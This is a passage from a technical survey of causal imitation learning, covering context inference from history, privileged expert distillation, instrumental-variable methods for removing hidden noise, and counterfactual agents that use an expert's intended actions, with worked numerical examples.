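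In a test with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the expert knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Cloning from 25 recordings did worse when the learner saw the last five steps than when it saw only the current one. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply with the same history.

### Practising without the expert

A human expert may be unavailable or too expensive to question thousands of times. Vuorio and colleagues replace the expert's answers with practice in the environment, and still use the expert's old recordings:

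1. The learner acts in the environment with its current policy and records what happens.
2. It trains an inference network to summarise each history as an estimate θ̂ of the context, together with a second network that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and θ̂.
3. It applies the inference network to the expert's recordings, which gives an estimated context for each.
4. It clones the expert's actions from the state and θ̂.
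5. It repeats these steps with the improved policy.

In step 2, the two networks together maximise

E[ log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ̂) ] − β · KL( q_t ‖ q_{t−1} )

where q_t is the estimated distribution of the context after t steps. The first term rewards good predictions of the next state, and the second penalises changes of opinion that do not improve them. Since the learner doesn't know θ when it practises, its actions are useless as evidence about θ, and the inference network has to rely on how the environment responds. The learner therefore avoids self-delusion when it uses the same network after deployment. It starts with a guess, acts as the expert would if that guess were right, and updates the guess after each step.

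Vuorio and colleagues tested this on three control tasks. In a lunar-lander game, the controls of the left and right engines might be reversed, and 15% of the learner's actions were replaced by random ones. The other tasks were a version of HalfCheetah and one in which an ant robot had to run to a goal it could sense only with noise. The method clearly outperformed cloning with a memory in all three. It matched DAgger in two and came close in the ant task, where the learner may set off in the wrong direction and benefits from an expert showing it how to recover. The experiments used unlimited expert recordings, so they do not show how well the method works with a small dataset.

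The results from Vuorio and colleagues also cast doubt on the earlier HalfCheetah experiment. They found that cloning with a memory did as well as DAgger on that task when recordings were unlimited, and they suggest that the gap Swamy and colleagues reported may have come from too few recordings. In the tests by Vuorio and colleagues, the gap appeared only after they made the speed indicator random 20% of the time. This fits the two-box example, since a reliable indicator outweighs the misleading evidence from past actions.

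GAIL also practises in the environment without querying the expert, and Swamy and colleagues' theory covers methods of this kind. In Vuorio and colleagues' tests, GAIL outperformed cloning in the lunar-lander game but did worse in the other two tasks. It also failed in the five-armed game, where the expert acts partly at random, because a deterministic policy can always maximise the reward that GAIL learns.

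### Can recordings alone be enough?

Ortega and colleagues argue that an engineer who has only recordings cannot, in general, train a learner to treat its actions as interventions. If the learner picks a different action from the one recorded, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, since that recording may come from a different context.

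In the two-box example, recordings that contain only one pick and one report can't separate the expert's accuracy from the sensor's. If the expert picks the correct box 90% of the time and the sensor is accurate 80% of the time, the report is "right" in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of recordings. An 80% accurate expert with a 90% accurate sensor also gives 74%, so no number of recordings can distinguish the two cases. The learner should still behave differently in them. After two reports that box 1 is wrong, it should pick box 1 with probability 0.15 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

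Longer recordings can show how accurate the expert is. If the prize stays in the same box for two rounds, a 90% expert picks the same box twice in 82% of recordings and an 80% expert in 68%. The engineer can infer the accuracy this way only if they know the general form of the model, for example that the two picks are independent given the prize's location.

Vuorio and colleagues prove a general version (Theorem 1). They assume infinitely many recordings of infinite length, in each of which the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often. Each recording i then reveals its own transition probabilities p_i and its own expert policy. The learner gives each recording a weight proportional to

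∏_t p_i(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

for its own history of states and actions, and follows the weighted average of the recorded policies. The weights do not include the expert's action probabilities, so the learner's past actions again count as interventions.

Swamy and colleagues describe interaction as necessary to prevent latching. The theorem describes an exception, but few real datasets come close to meeting its conditions. Recordings of the best experts are often the least suitable, because an expert who never opens the wrong box never shows how the sensor responds to a wrong choice.

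### Experts that see everything in the simulator

In robotics, the expert is often another program. An engineer first trains the expert in a simulator, giving it access to the full state, including the exact position of every object. The engineer then trains a learner to copy the expert using only camera images. Researchers call this privileged expert distillation. It has worked well for autonomous driving and legged robots, partly because engineers can query the simulated expert as many times as they need.

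But such an expert never has to look for information, so it cannot show the learner how to do so. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a learner trained to copy a privileged expert ends up with the average of the expert's behaviour over everything it cannot distinguish:

π(a | o) = E[ π_E(a | s) | o ]

One example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The learner starts in the middle and can see only a short distance. The expert always walks straight to the goal, which is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The learner copies these frequencies, so it steps left or right at random until it sees one of the ends.

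In a corridor with ten cells on each side, where the learner can see one cell ahead, this takes 91 steps on average. A learner that walked to one end to look, and turned back if the goal wasn't there, would need 19. Querying the expert doesn't solve the problem, because the expert always gives the direction of the goal and never recommends going to look. The five-armed game avoids this problem because every pull provides some information, even when the learner isn't seeking it.

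In another example, one door is locked with a code that never changes and hides a reward of 1. Of three unlocked doors, one hides a reward of 2 and the other two each hide a reward of −2. The expert knows which unlocked door is good and always opens it. A learner that copies this expert picks one of the three at random and scores −0.67 on average. It could have scored 1 by learning the code.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, imitates the expert only where the learner can see enough to do so. An auxiliary network trains by pure imitation on the learner's observations. Its distance d from the expert's action probabilities in a given state then determines the weight w = e^(−αd) in the learner's loss:

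w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss)

Where the auxiliary network can predict the expert, w is close to 1 and the learner imitates. Where it cannot, w is close to 0 and the learner relies on the reward. The results on four of their tasks were:

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Imitation | Both combined | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors (reward) | 0 | −0.59 | −0.17 | 1 |
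| Crossing lava (reward) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Navigating to a point (success) | 79.0% | 76.7% | 78.2% | 88.2% |
| Navigating to an object (success) | 31.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 29.9% |

The advantage is largest in the door task, which was designed to have a large gap between what the expert and the learner can see. In object navigation, ADVISOR was ahead after a tenth of the training, with 22.7% success against 11.1% for plain reinforcement learning, but plain reinforcement learning ended slightly ahead.

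According to Weihs and colleagues, Warrington and co-authors instead train the expert and learner together, so that the expert adapts to the learner. In the corridor, such an expert would have to give up the direct route and demonstrate how to look for the goal. This only works if the engineer can retrain the expert, which rules out human experts and fixed planning programs.

### Copying a privileged expert or learning from reward

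ADVISOR needs a reward during training, which the original imitation problem doesn't provide. Once an engineer has written a reward for the simulator, reinforcement learning without an expert is also an option. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) investigates when copying a privileged expert is the better choice.

Their analysis depends on how well the learner can infer the state from its history. Let b_t(s) be the correct probability of state s given everything the learner has observed up to step t. The decodability error,

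ε_t = E[ 1 − max_s b_t(s) ],

is the average probability that the learner's best guess of the state is wrong. Consider a learner that draws a state at random from b_t and does what the expert would do there, which is also how the learner in the two-box example acts if it treats its picks as interventions. Song and colleagues prove that it falls short of the expert by at most 2 · Σ ε_t, if the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The sum grows with the length of the task. With an error of 1% at each of 100 steps, the bound is 2 and guarantees nothing.

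In a theoretical model, copying the expert is competitive with reinforcement learning if the environment is deterministic, but randomness can cause losses that no amount of training removes. Once a learner has identified the state of a deterministic environment, it can calculate every later state from its own actions. Random disturbances create new uncertainty at each step. The privileged expert never has to allow for this uncertainty because it sees the result of each disturbance, whereas reinforcement learning can find a policy that does allow for it.

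Experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, in which the learner saw the last three observations, were consistent with this. Copying became less competitive as Song and colleagues added more noise to the motors. They also found that an expert trained with extra motor noise was sometimes better to copy than one trained for the actual task. Such an expert tends to act more smoothly, so the learner's performance suffers less when it confuses two similar states.

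Copying still usually converges faster and more reliably than reinforcement learning without access to the state, so many recent systems combine the two. *PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner with privileged information to guide a reinforcement learner during training. The paper reports faster learning and better final performance, and the resulting policy ran on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot.

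Another option is to give the privileged information to the critic, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates how good an action was. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes this design as widely used for robots trained in simulation. During training, the critic receives the full state, while the policy receives only observations. Because the policy doesn't have to copy an expert who sees more, it can learn to look around when this leads to more reward later. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses a privileged critic to train this kind of behavior and shows that a particular training method requires one when the state is partly hidden.

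A system that combines guidance with its own judgement may also need to detect when important information is missing. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) examines a common measure of uncertainty in autonomous driving, the disagreement among several networks' predictions. The measure failed when other objects blocked the view and the networks had been trained to predict the masked observations. A likely reason is that the networks can all make the same predictions about what the sensors will show without having any information about a hidden car.

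### When history does not help

All these methods for inferring the context fail if the context doesn't affect what the learner observes. In Swamy and colleagues' five-armed game, this happens when the feedback is wrong exactly half the time. The learner then can't find out which arm is correct, however many times it pulls them. A context that affects only the latent reward can't be inferred either, because the learner never observes the reward.

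History also doesn't help if the hidden variable takes a new, independent value at every step. In the exclusive-or version of the drone example, the tail light depends on a fresh coin flip each time, so past traffic provides no information about the present light. The learner still scores one half however long it watches. Swamy and colleagues studied fixed contexts for this reason.

Many real variables lie between these extremes. Vuorio and colleagues mention a road whose conditions change from one section to the next, which violates their assumption of a fixed context. How much this matters depends on how quickly the learner can identify each new context. In the two-box example, three reports for the same box raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.985, so a learner would lose little if the prize moved every hundred rounds, but a great deal if it moved every two or three.

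Inferring the context does not remove hidden noise such as the wind on the quadcopter either, because the noise distorts the recorded actions. Shao and colleagues address both problems with DML-IL, which uses history to make up for variables that only the expert sees and uses instrumental variables to remove the noise.

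## Removing hidden noise with instrumental variables

To remove the wind's effect from the quadcopter recordings, the learner has to work out which heading the pilot intended. It can ask the pilot, as DAgger does, since the wind doesn't affect the answer. Swamy and colleagues instead estimate the intended heading from the recordings alone, with instrumental variables, a technique economists have used since the 1920s.

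The wind contaminates the craft's position, but the pilot needs the position to steer, so we cannot leave it out the way Tagor and colleagues leave out the ant's compass.

### Why regression stays biased

A linear model shows the problem. Let s_t be the craft's distance from a straight line and a_t the distance it heads for next. The pilot always aims to halve the deviation:

s_t = a_{t−1} + ε_t

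a_t = 0.5 s_t + u_t

u_t = e_t + e_{t−1}

Here e_t is a gust that lasts for two steps, ε_t is a random jolt, and all the shocks are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The learner should find a slope of 0.5.

Putting the second and third lines into the first gives s_t = 0.5 s_{t−1} + e_{t−1} + e_{t−2} + ε_t. The gust e_{t−1} therefore appears in the position s_t and again in the noise u_t. It is the only shock they share, so Cov(s_t, u_t) = 1. The variance V of the position follows from the same equation:

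V = 0.25 V + 2 + 1 + 2 · 0.5 · 1, so V = 16/3

Regressing actions on states gives

Cov(s_t, a_t) / Var(s_t) = 0.5 + 1/V = 0.5 + 3/16 = 0.6875

More recordings only bring the estimate closer to 0.6875. The estimate includes part of the wind's effect as if the pilot had intended it, so the clone corrects 31% of each deviation instead of half. In the same wind, the clone's average squared distance from the line is 8.3, compared with 5.3 for the pilot.

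### The previous position as an instrument

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a variable that is independent of the noise, is related to the input, and affects the output only through the input. The previous position s_{t−1} meets all three conditions in this model. The gusts in u_t arrived too late to affect s_{t−1}, the previous position influences the current one, and the pilot reacts only to the current position.

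For a linear relationship, the corrected slope is the ratio of two covariances:

Cov(s_{t−1}, s_t) = 0.5 · 16/3 + 1 = 11/3

Cov(s_{t−1}, a_t) = 0.5 · 11/3 + 0 = 11/6

The ratio is 0.5, the pilot's true slope. The zero in the second line is Cov(s_{t−1}, u_t), and the method depends on it.

The learner can get the same answer in two stages. It first predicts the current position from the previous one, which gives 0.6875 s_{t−1}, and then regresses the recorded action on this prediction. The prediction is uncorrelated with the gust that distorted the action, because that gust averages to zero for any given previous position.

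The correction works without a π-backdoor set because it relies on additional assumptions. Swamy and colleagues require the noise to be added to the expert's action, an assumption that the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls strong. If noise could combine with the action in any way, the recordings would give only upper and lower bounds on what the expert intended. The noise must also average zero, because the method would treat a constant push to the left from the wind as part of the pilot's policy.

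### DoubIL and ResiduIL

Real policies are seldom linear. The general requirement is that the learner's errors average zero for every value of the instrument:

E[ a_t − π(s_t) | s_{t−1} ] = 0

Economists call this a conditional moment restriction. Swamy and colleagues offer two algorithms for finding a policy that satisfies it. DoubIL needs a simulator and clones twice:

1. It trains an ordinary clone, which is biased by the wind.
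2. It places the simulated craft in each recorded state s_{t−1}, lets the clone act, and stores the simulated next state s̃_t.
3. It trains a new policy to predict the recorded action a_t from s̃_t.

The simulated state cannot contain the gust that distorted the recorded action. However, the moment restriction concerns averages, so one simulated state per recorded state may not be enough. In the linear example, DoubIL finds the slope 0.5 if the simulator returns the average next position. If the simulator adds a random jolt each time, the slope falls to 0.36, because random variation in a regression's input flattens the estimated slope. Swamy and colleagues note that unbiased training requires at least two draws for each recorded state, but their printed algorithm uses only one.

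ResiduIL needs no simulator. It sets up a game between the policy and an adversary f:

min_π max_f E[ 2 (a_t − π(s_t)) · f(s_{t−1}) − f(s_{t−1})² ]

The adversary predicts the policy's error from the previous state. Its best prediction is the average error given s_{t−1}, so the policy can reduce the objective to zero only by satisfying the moment restriction. In the linear example, the clone's error averages −0.13 s_{t−1}, which the adversary can detect. With a slope of 0.5, the error averages zero for every value of s_{t−1}.

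Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a lunar lander and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. They added new random noise to each of the expert's actions, plus the noise from the previous step. Both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did, and on the two robots they nearly matched the expert's performance with enough data.

The difference between the clone and the corrected policy equals the average noise in each state, E[u | s], which is 0.1875 s_t in the linear example. If the instrument is valid, a large difference in a big dataset suggests that noise has distorted the recordings and shows in which states.

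### How a weak instrument costs performance

An instrument that is only loosely related to the current state leaves the policy poorly determined. Swamy and colleagues measure this with κ, the largest possible ratio between a policy's error in imitating the expert and its violation of the moment restriction. If the violation is at most ε, then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ c · κ · ε · T²

where J is the expected total reward, T the number of steps, and c depends on the shape of the noise (½ for standard normal noise). The bound compares the learner with an expert who flies in the same wind.

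In the linear example, κ is 1/0.6875, or about 1.5, when the previous position is the instrument. Each further step back doubles κ, so it reaches 23 for a position five steps ago. The amount of data needed for the same precision quadruples with each step. This growth is a problem if gusts last longer, because the learner then has to use older states.

### Treating noise and expert-only variables together

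A pilot may also react to something that the learner cannot see. Shao and colleagues combine both problems in one model, in which the recorded action is

a_t = π_E(s_t, u°_t) + u^ε_t

The expert sees u°_t, which may affect the reward, but does not see the noise u^ε_t, which affects the reward only through states and actions. Both may change during an episode and influence the next state.

Since the learner doesn't observe u°_t, it cannot copy π_E exactly. Shao and colleagues aim for the best prediction of the intended action from the history h_t of states and actions up to the current state:

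π_h(h_t) = E[ π_E(s_t, u°_t) | h_t ]

Cloning from the history gives something else:

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[u^ε_t | h_t]

The last term is not zero, because past states and actions contain information about the noise. In the linear example, a_{t−1} − 0.5 s_{t−1} equals the previous noise u_{t−1}, half of which is still present at time t. The history that helps the learner infer what the expert knew therefore also helps it copy the wind's effect on the expert's actions.

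To separate the two, Shao and colleagues assume a noise horizon k, meaning that noise values k steps apart are independent. A history that ends k steps ago, h_{t−k}, then contains no information about the current noise. Averaging both sides over everything that can follow h_{t−k} removes the noise term and leaves

E[ a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k} ] = 0

This is a conditional moment restriction with the old history as the instrument. In the linear example k is 2, so this rule uses positions up to s_{t−2}, one step further back than necessary. The extra step allows for noise that affects the state directly as well as through the action.

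### How DML-IL works

DML-IL looks for a policy that satisfies this restriction. It needs the recordings and a value for k, and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a roll-out model to predict, from an old history h_{t−k}, how the next k steps will go and which action will follow.
2. It draws an old history from the recordings and uses the model to generate a continuation ĥ_t and an action â_t.
3. It adjusts a policy network to reduce the difference between â_t and the network's output for ĥ_t.
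4. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

The policy can infer the expert-only variable from the history before t − k, while the generated part replaces the steps in which the recorded noise would mislead it. As with DoubIL, the restriction applies to averages, so comparing a single generated action with a single generated history does not enforce it.

Errors in the roll-out model can bias the policy. To reduce this bias, a version of DML-IL with cross-fitting divides the recordings into several parts and, for each part, uses a roll-out model trained only on the others. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, builds DML-IL on a more general estimator for moment restrictions. The estimator's error shrinks under standard conditions in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size, so four times as much data halves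 it.

For a deterministic expert, Shao and colleagues prove that

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

Here ε is again the violation of the moment restriction, and ν measures the weakness of the instrument, as κ did. The new term δ measures how much of the expert-only variable the history does not reveal. If there is no such variable, or the history reveals it completely, δ is zero and the bound matches that of Swamy and colleagues. The bound is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed T, so over 500 steps the bound is informative only if the expression in brackets is below 0.002.

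### A gap in the argument

The moment restriction alone does not rule out the history-based clone, E[a_t | h_t]. Averaging the clone over everything that can follow h_{t−k} gives E[a_t | h_{t−k}], so it satisfies the restriction even though it includes the effect of the noise. Normally the function being learned must not take the instrument as an input, but here the old history is both instrument and input.

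Swamy and colleagues avoid this because their policy may use only the current state. In the linear example, 0.5 is the only slope that satisfies the restriction. DML-IL needs some other limit on the set of policies. If the set includes the clone, ν is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The experiments may succeed because training on generated histories steers the network away from the clone, but the theorem does not explain why it would.

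### Results on simulated robots

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on the ticket-pricing example and on three simulated robots in MuJoCo (Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper). The robots had to run at a target speed that changed during the episode and that only the expert could see. The researchers rescaled the recorded positions by the target speed so that a learner could infer it from history. They also added noise to states and actions, and trained each learner on 40 recordings of 500 steps.

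DML-IL earned the highest average reward in all four environments. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but did not track the target speed. Cloning failed to learn a useful policy with or without access to the history, so inferring the expert's information did not help while the noise remained. DML-IL's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In the pricing task, it had almost disappeared at a horizon of 20 steps, because a history that old contained little information about current demand.

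The choice of estimator also mattered. When Shao and colleagues replaced DML-IL's estimator with two other methods for solving moment restrictions, neither learned a good policy for the Ant robot.

In a further test, the true noise horizon was 10 but the researchers gave the algorithm a smaller k. They scaled the rewards so that 1 is the expert's performance without noise and 0 is that of a random policy:

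| k given to DML-IL | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The reward on Half Cheetah held up under a moderate error in k, then fell by half between k = 6 and k = 5, while the reward on the pricing task declined steadily. The standard deviations for Half Cheetah are mostly between 0.12 and 0.23, so small differences in that column mean little. A k that is too large keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. Shao and colleagues leave the engineer to choose k from knowledge of the task, because it is generally impossible to confirm from recordings that an instrument is valid.

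### Testing a candidate instrument

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find the right instrument from the data. They first show that using the wrong one hurts performance. DoubIL and ResiduIL performed significantly worse when each disturbance affected three actions in a row instead of two.

The linear example shows why. If gusts last three steps, then u_t = e_t + e_{t−1} + e_{t−2} and the gust e_{t−2} has already moved the craft by step t − 1. Cloning now gives a slope of 0.79. Using s_{t−1} as the instrument gives 0.65, which is better but still wrong, and using s_{t−2} gives 0.5.

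Their model, called C2L, allows noise to last for any fixed number of steps. To test a past state s_k, they fit a function l so that the residual

R = a_t − l(s_t)

averages zero for every value of s_k. They then test whether R is fully independent of s_k. If s_k is a valid instrument, l is the expert's policy and R is pure noise, which has nothing to do with s_k. If s_k is invalid, l is wrong, and R may still depend on s_k in some way other than through its average, for example by varying more when s_k is large.

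The algorithm starts with s_{t−1} and goes back one step at a time until a state passes. Stopping at the first state that passes makes sense because more recent states are stronger instruments. The algorithm then learns the policy with an extended version of DoubIL or ResiduIL.

The test cannot work if everything is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, because a residual that is uncorrelated with s_k is then also independent of it, so every candidate passes. With three-step Gaussian gusts, the test would accept s_{t−1} and the wrong slope of 0.65. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear models with some non-Gaussian noise, the test identifies valid instruments exactly given unlimited data. Their theorem for nonlinear models is less informative because it assumes that a certain derivative of the joint density of R and s_k is never zero when l is wrong, which amounts to assuming that R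 and s_k are then dependent.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on the lunar lander, HalfCheetah and Ant, using 10 to 50 recordings and noise that lasted three to seven steps. The algorithm eventually picked the right instrument in more than 80% of cases for every noise distribution, and in about 90% for HalfCheetah and Ant. The resulting policies imitated the expert better than those from cloning, DoubIL or ResiduIL, especially with few recordings. The test also worked with Gaussian noise, presumably because these environments are not linear. With little data, however, passing the test may only mean that it was too weak to detect a dependence.

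### Noise that fades slowly

All these methods assume that the noise stops mattering after a fixed number of steps. A real wind may instead fade gradually. Suppose that in the linear example u_t = ρ u_{t−1} + e_t, so that a fraction ρ of the noise carries over to the next step. No past state is then a perfectly valid instrument, and the estimated slopes are:

| ρ | Clone | s_{t−1} as instrument | s_{t−2} | s_{t−5} |
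|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

When ρ is 0.3, using an older position as the instrument brings the estimate close to the true slope of 0.5. When ρ is 0.8, it hardly helps, and the estimate approaches 0.8 instead. The pilot halves every deviation, so in that case the effect of an old position fades faster than the wind does, and the old position predicts the current one mostly because the same wind affected both. An engineer therefore has to know that the noise fades faster than the influence of past states, not just that it fades. If the wind lasts for the whole flight, there is no valid instrument.

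Shao and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that noise is additive when it comes from wind on an aircraft or from costs that add up to a price, but not in much of healthcare, where hidden factors typically combine in more complicated ways.

### Does the reward favour removing the noise?

Removing the noise recovers what the expert intended to do, which may not earn the highest reward. If the reward is for staying close to the line and the learner flies in the same wind, the pilot's rule is far from the best. A deviation to the left suggests a gust that is still blowing, so the learner should aim slightly to the right of the line. With a slope of −0.38, the learner's average squared distance from the line would be 2.6, about half the pilot's. No imitation method could find this slope without information about the reward.

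The recorded disturbance may also have been useful. One of Swamy and colleagues' examples is shared control, where a machine assists a human user and the executed action is the user's intended action plus the assistance. A learner that filters out the assistance copies the unaided user. If the assistance kept the user away from obstacles and is absent when the learner acts, the learner may do worse than the assisted user did in the recordings. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the learner can do better or worse than the demonstrator when the noise distribution changes, for example better on a calmer day.

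The engineer has to decide what counts as noise, because the methods separate signals by how long they last, not by whether they matter. If the driver sees a brake light for one second and nothing in the older history predicts it, DML-IL can't distinguish it from a gust of wind, so it removes the driver's reaction. The learner also copies a slow drift in the steering that outlasts the chosen horizon, because the method can't distinguish the drift from the driver's judgement.

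## Keeping the expert's judgement available at run time

In most of the approaches so far, the learner uses the expert only during training. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems*, argue that an expert who sees what the learner cannot is still useful after training, even if the learner has a perfect model of its environment. Before each step, the learner finds out what the expert would do if left in charge, and uses this intended action as an extra input. The intended action can help even when the hidden variable takes a new value at every step, in which case history does not help.

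### What a gambler's inclination reveals

The idea goes back to Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. In their example, a casino installs two slot machines, M1 and M2. Without knowing it, gamblers choose between them according to whether they are drunk (D) and whether a machine is blinking (B). D and B are independent fair coins, and a gambler picks M1 if they are equal and M2 if they differ. The machines detect both conditions and set the probability of winning accordingly. Asterisks mark the gamblers' own choices:

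| | D = 0, B = 0 | D = 0, B = 1 | D = 1, B = 0 | D = 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers win 15% of the time on either machine, although the law requires a payout of 30%. State inspectors test the machines by paying gamblers to play one chosen at random. Each machine then pays out exactly 30%, so the casino passes. Standard bandit algorithms, which learn by trial which of several options pays best, can't beat 30%, because neither machine is better on average.

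A gambler can win more than 30% of the time by noticing which machine they are drawn to and playing the other one. A gambler drawn to M1 must be in the first or last column, where M2 pays out with probability 0.50 or 0.40. A gambler drawn to M2 must be in one of the middle columns, where M1 has those same probabilities. Playing against the inclination therefore wins 45% of the time, and the gambler doesn't need to know what caused the inclination.

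Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a decision rule. A standard algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)]. Their rule looks for the highest

E[ Y_a | X = x ]

where x is the intended action and Y_a is the reward that action a would bring in the same situation. This is a counterfactual quantity when a and x differ, because it concerns people who were about to do x and asks what would happen if they did a.

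If a equals x, the recordings already contain the answer, which is 0.15. With two actions, the inspectors' experiment supplies the other value. Half the gamblers they sent to M2 would have gone there anyway, so

0.30 = 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.5 · E[ Y_M2 | X = M1 ]

and the unknown term is 0.45. The recordings and the experiment each make the machines look identical, but together they show that gamblers should switch.

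### Randomising the action while recording the intention

With three or more actions, an equation like this has several unknowns, so the learner needs another kind of experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues propose the following procedure, which later papers call counterfactual randomisation:

1. Let the person choose, but interrupt before the choice takes effect, and record it as the intended action.
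2. Draw the actual action at random.
3. Carry out that action and record the reward.
4. Average the rewards separately for each pair of intended and actual actions.

An ordinary randomised trial skips the first step. It removes the influence of hidden conditions on the action, but also loses whatever the person's own choice would have revealed about those conditions.

The learner can also improve its choices while it collects the data. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a probability distribution over the payoff of each option, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest value. The causal version keeps separate distributions for each intention and uses the recordings to estimate the payoff of following that intention. In simulations of 1,000 plays, the standard algorithm won 150 fewer plays on average than a player who always made the best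 choice. A version that used the intention as an ordinary input won 11 fewer, and the full causal version won 0.9 fewer. Most of the improvement comes from knowing the intention, and the recordings mainly help the learner avoid some early mistakes.

In a second casino, either kind of data can be misleading on its own. Gamblers who choose M1 win 40% of the time and those who choose M2 win only 15%, yet under random assignment gamblers win slightly more often on M2, 37.5% of the time against 35% on M1. The best strategy is again to switch, which wins 60% of the time for people drawn to M1 and 30% for people drawn to M2.

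### The experimental agent and the counterfactual agent

Zhang and Bareinboim extend the idea to tasks with many steps, in which each action also affects the next state. They compare two agents. The experimental agent ignores the expert and chooses its action from the states it has seen and the actions it has taken:

x_t = π_t( s₁, …, s_t, x₁, …, x_{t−1} )

The counterfactual agent also receives the expert's intended actions up to the present:

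x_t = π_t( s₁, …, s_t, x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x′₁, …, x′_t )

The experimental agent deletes f_X, the function in the SCM that describes the expert's choices. The counterfactual agent leaves f_X running to produce the expert's current intention x′_t, then chooses whether to follow or override it.

If V\* is the highest expected total reward an agent can achieve, then V\*_exp ≤ V\*_ctf in every environment, because the counterfactual agent has all the experimental agent's inputs and can ignore the extra one. The result holds for any expert, even one who does worse than chance.

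The two values are equal if no hidden variable affects the expert's decision. Zhang and Bareinboim proved this for a restricted class of environments, and *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extended it to general ones. Without such a variable, the expert's choice depends only on what the agent also observes, and perhaps on chance, so it adds no information. The agent can sample an intention from the expert's known policy and do as well as it would with the expert's real one. An engineer can therefore drop the expert without loss under nearly the same condition that makes plain cloning safe.

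How hard it is to find the best policy depends on how long the hidden conditions last. If they are drawn afresh at each step and affect only the current action, the current reward and the next state, the pair (s_t, x′_t) contains everything the agent needs, so the agent can treat it as the state of a Markov decision process and use standard planning algorithms. If a hidden condition also affects the state the agent observes, earlier intentions may still matter. The agent must then track a probability for every possible hidden condition, which requires much more computation.

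### A physician who does worse than chance

In the main example of Zhang and Bareinboim, a hospital wants to automate the treatment of patients who return regularly. At each visit, a physician measures the patient's corticosteroid level S, which is low (0) or high (1), and decides whether to give a drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). The patient's health score Y is then either good or bad. The score also depends on the patient's mood M and wealth E, which the physician notices but the agent is not allowed to see for privacy reasons. At each visit, M and E are each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip, and the physician chooses X = S ⊕ M ⊕ E.

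For a patient with a low corticosteroid level, the probabilities of a good score are as follows, with asterisks for the physician's choices:

| | M = 0, E = 0 | M = 0, E = 1 | M = 1, E = 0 | M = 1, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.2* | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3* |
| Drug | 0.9 | 0.2* | 0.3* | 0.8 |

The physician picks the worse treatment in every column. An agent that cannot see the columns gets the average of a row, and both rows have the same average. Averaging over mood and wealth in both states gives:

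| | Physician's decision | Any choice blind to her decision | Reverse of her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low level (S = 0) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| High level (S = 1) | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The physician does worse than a coin toss because she responds to mood and wealth in exactly the wrong way. Her decision still shows whether the two are equal, which is all the agent needs to know. The agent can reverse her decision and do as well as if it could see both variables. Reversing the decision gains 0.6 at each visit, far more than the agent could gain by steering patients towards the better state, so the best policy is to reverse every decision.

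In a second experiment, the agents had to learn how treatments affect patients while treating them. The average rewards were 79.2 for the counterfactual agent, 50.2 for the experimental agent, 49.2 for random treatment and 19.2 for the physician. These are presumably percentages of visits with a good score, since each figure lies between the matching values for the two states. Warm-starting the counterfactual agent with 5,000 of the physician's recorded decisions cut the time to converge from 25 episodes to 2. The recordings show how well patients do on the treatment the physician chooses, so the agent has less to learn.

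A real physician is unlikely to be wrong this consistently, and the payoffs were chosen so that an agent working alone learns nothing from them. The example shows that the value of advice depends on the information in it and can be high even when the advice is bad.

Advice can be useless even when the expert sees something hidden. Suppose the physician noticed only mood and chose X = S ⊕ M. Her decision would then reveal the mood, but knowing the mood doesn't help without knowing wealth. With a good mood (M = 0) and a low level, for example, both treatments succeed 55% of the time on average. The two agents would do equally well, even though a hidden variable affects both her decision and the reward. Zhang and Bareinboim call human advice indispensable whenever it carries information about hidden states, which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem gives a condition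 under which an engineer can safely drop the expert, but it doesn't imply that dropping the expert causes a loss in every other case.

### Following needs no reward, but overriding does

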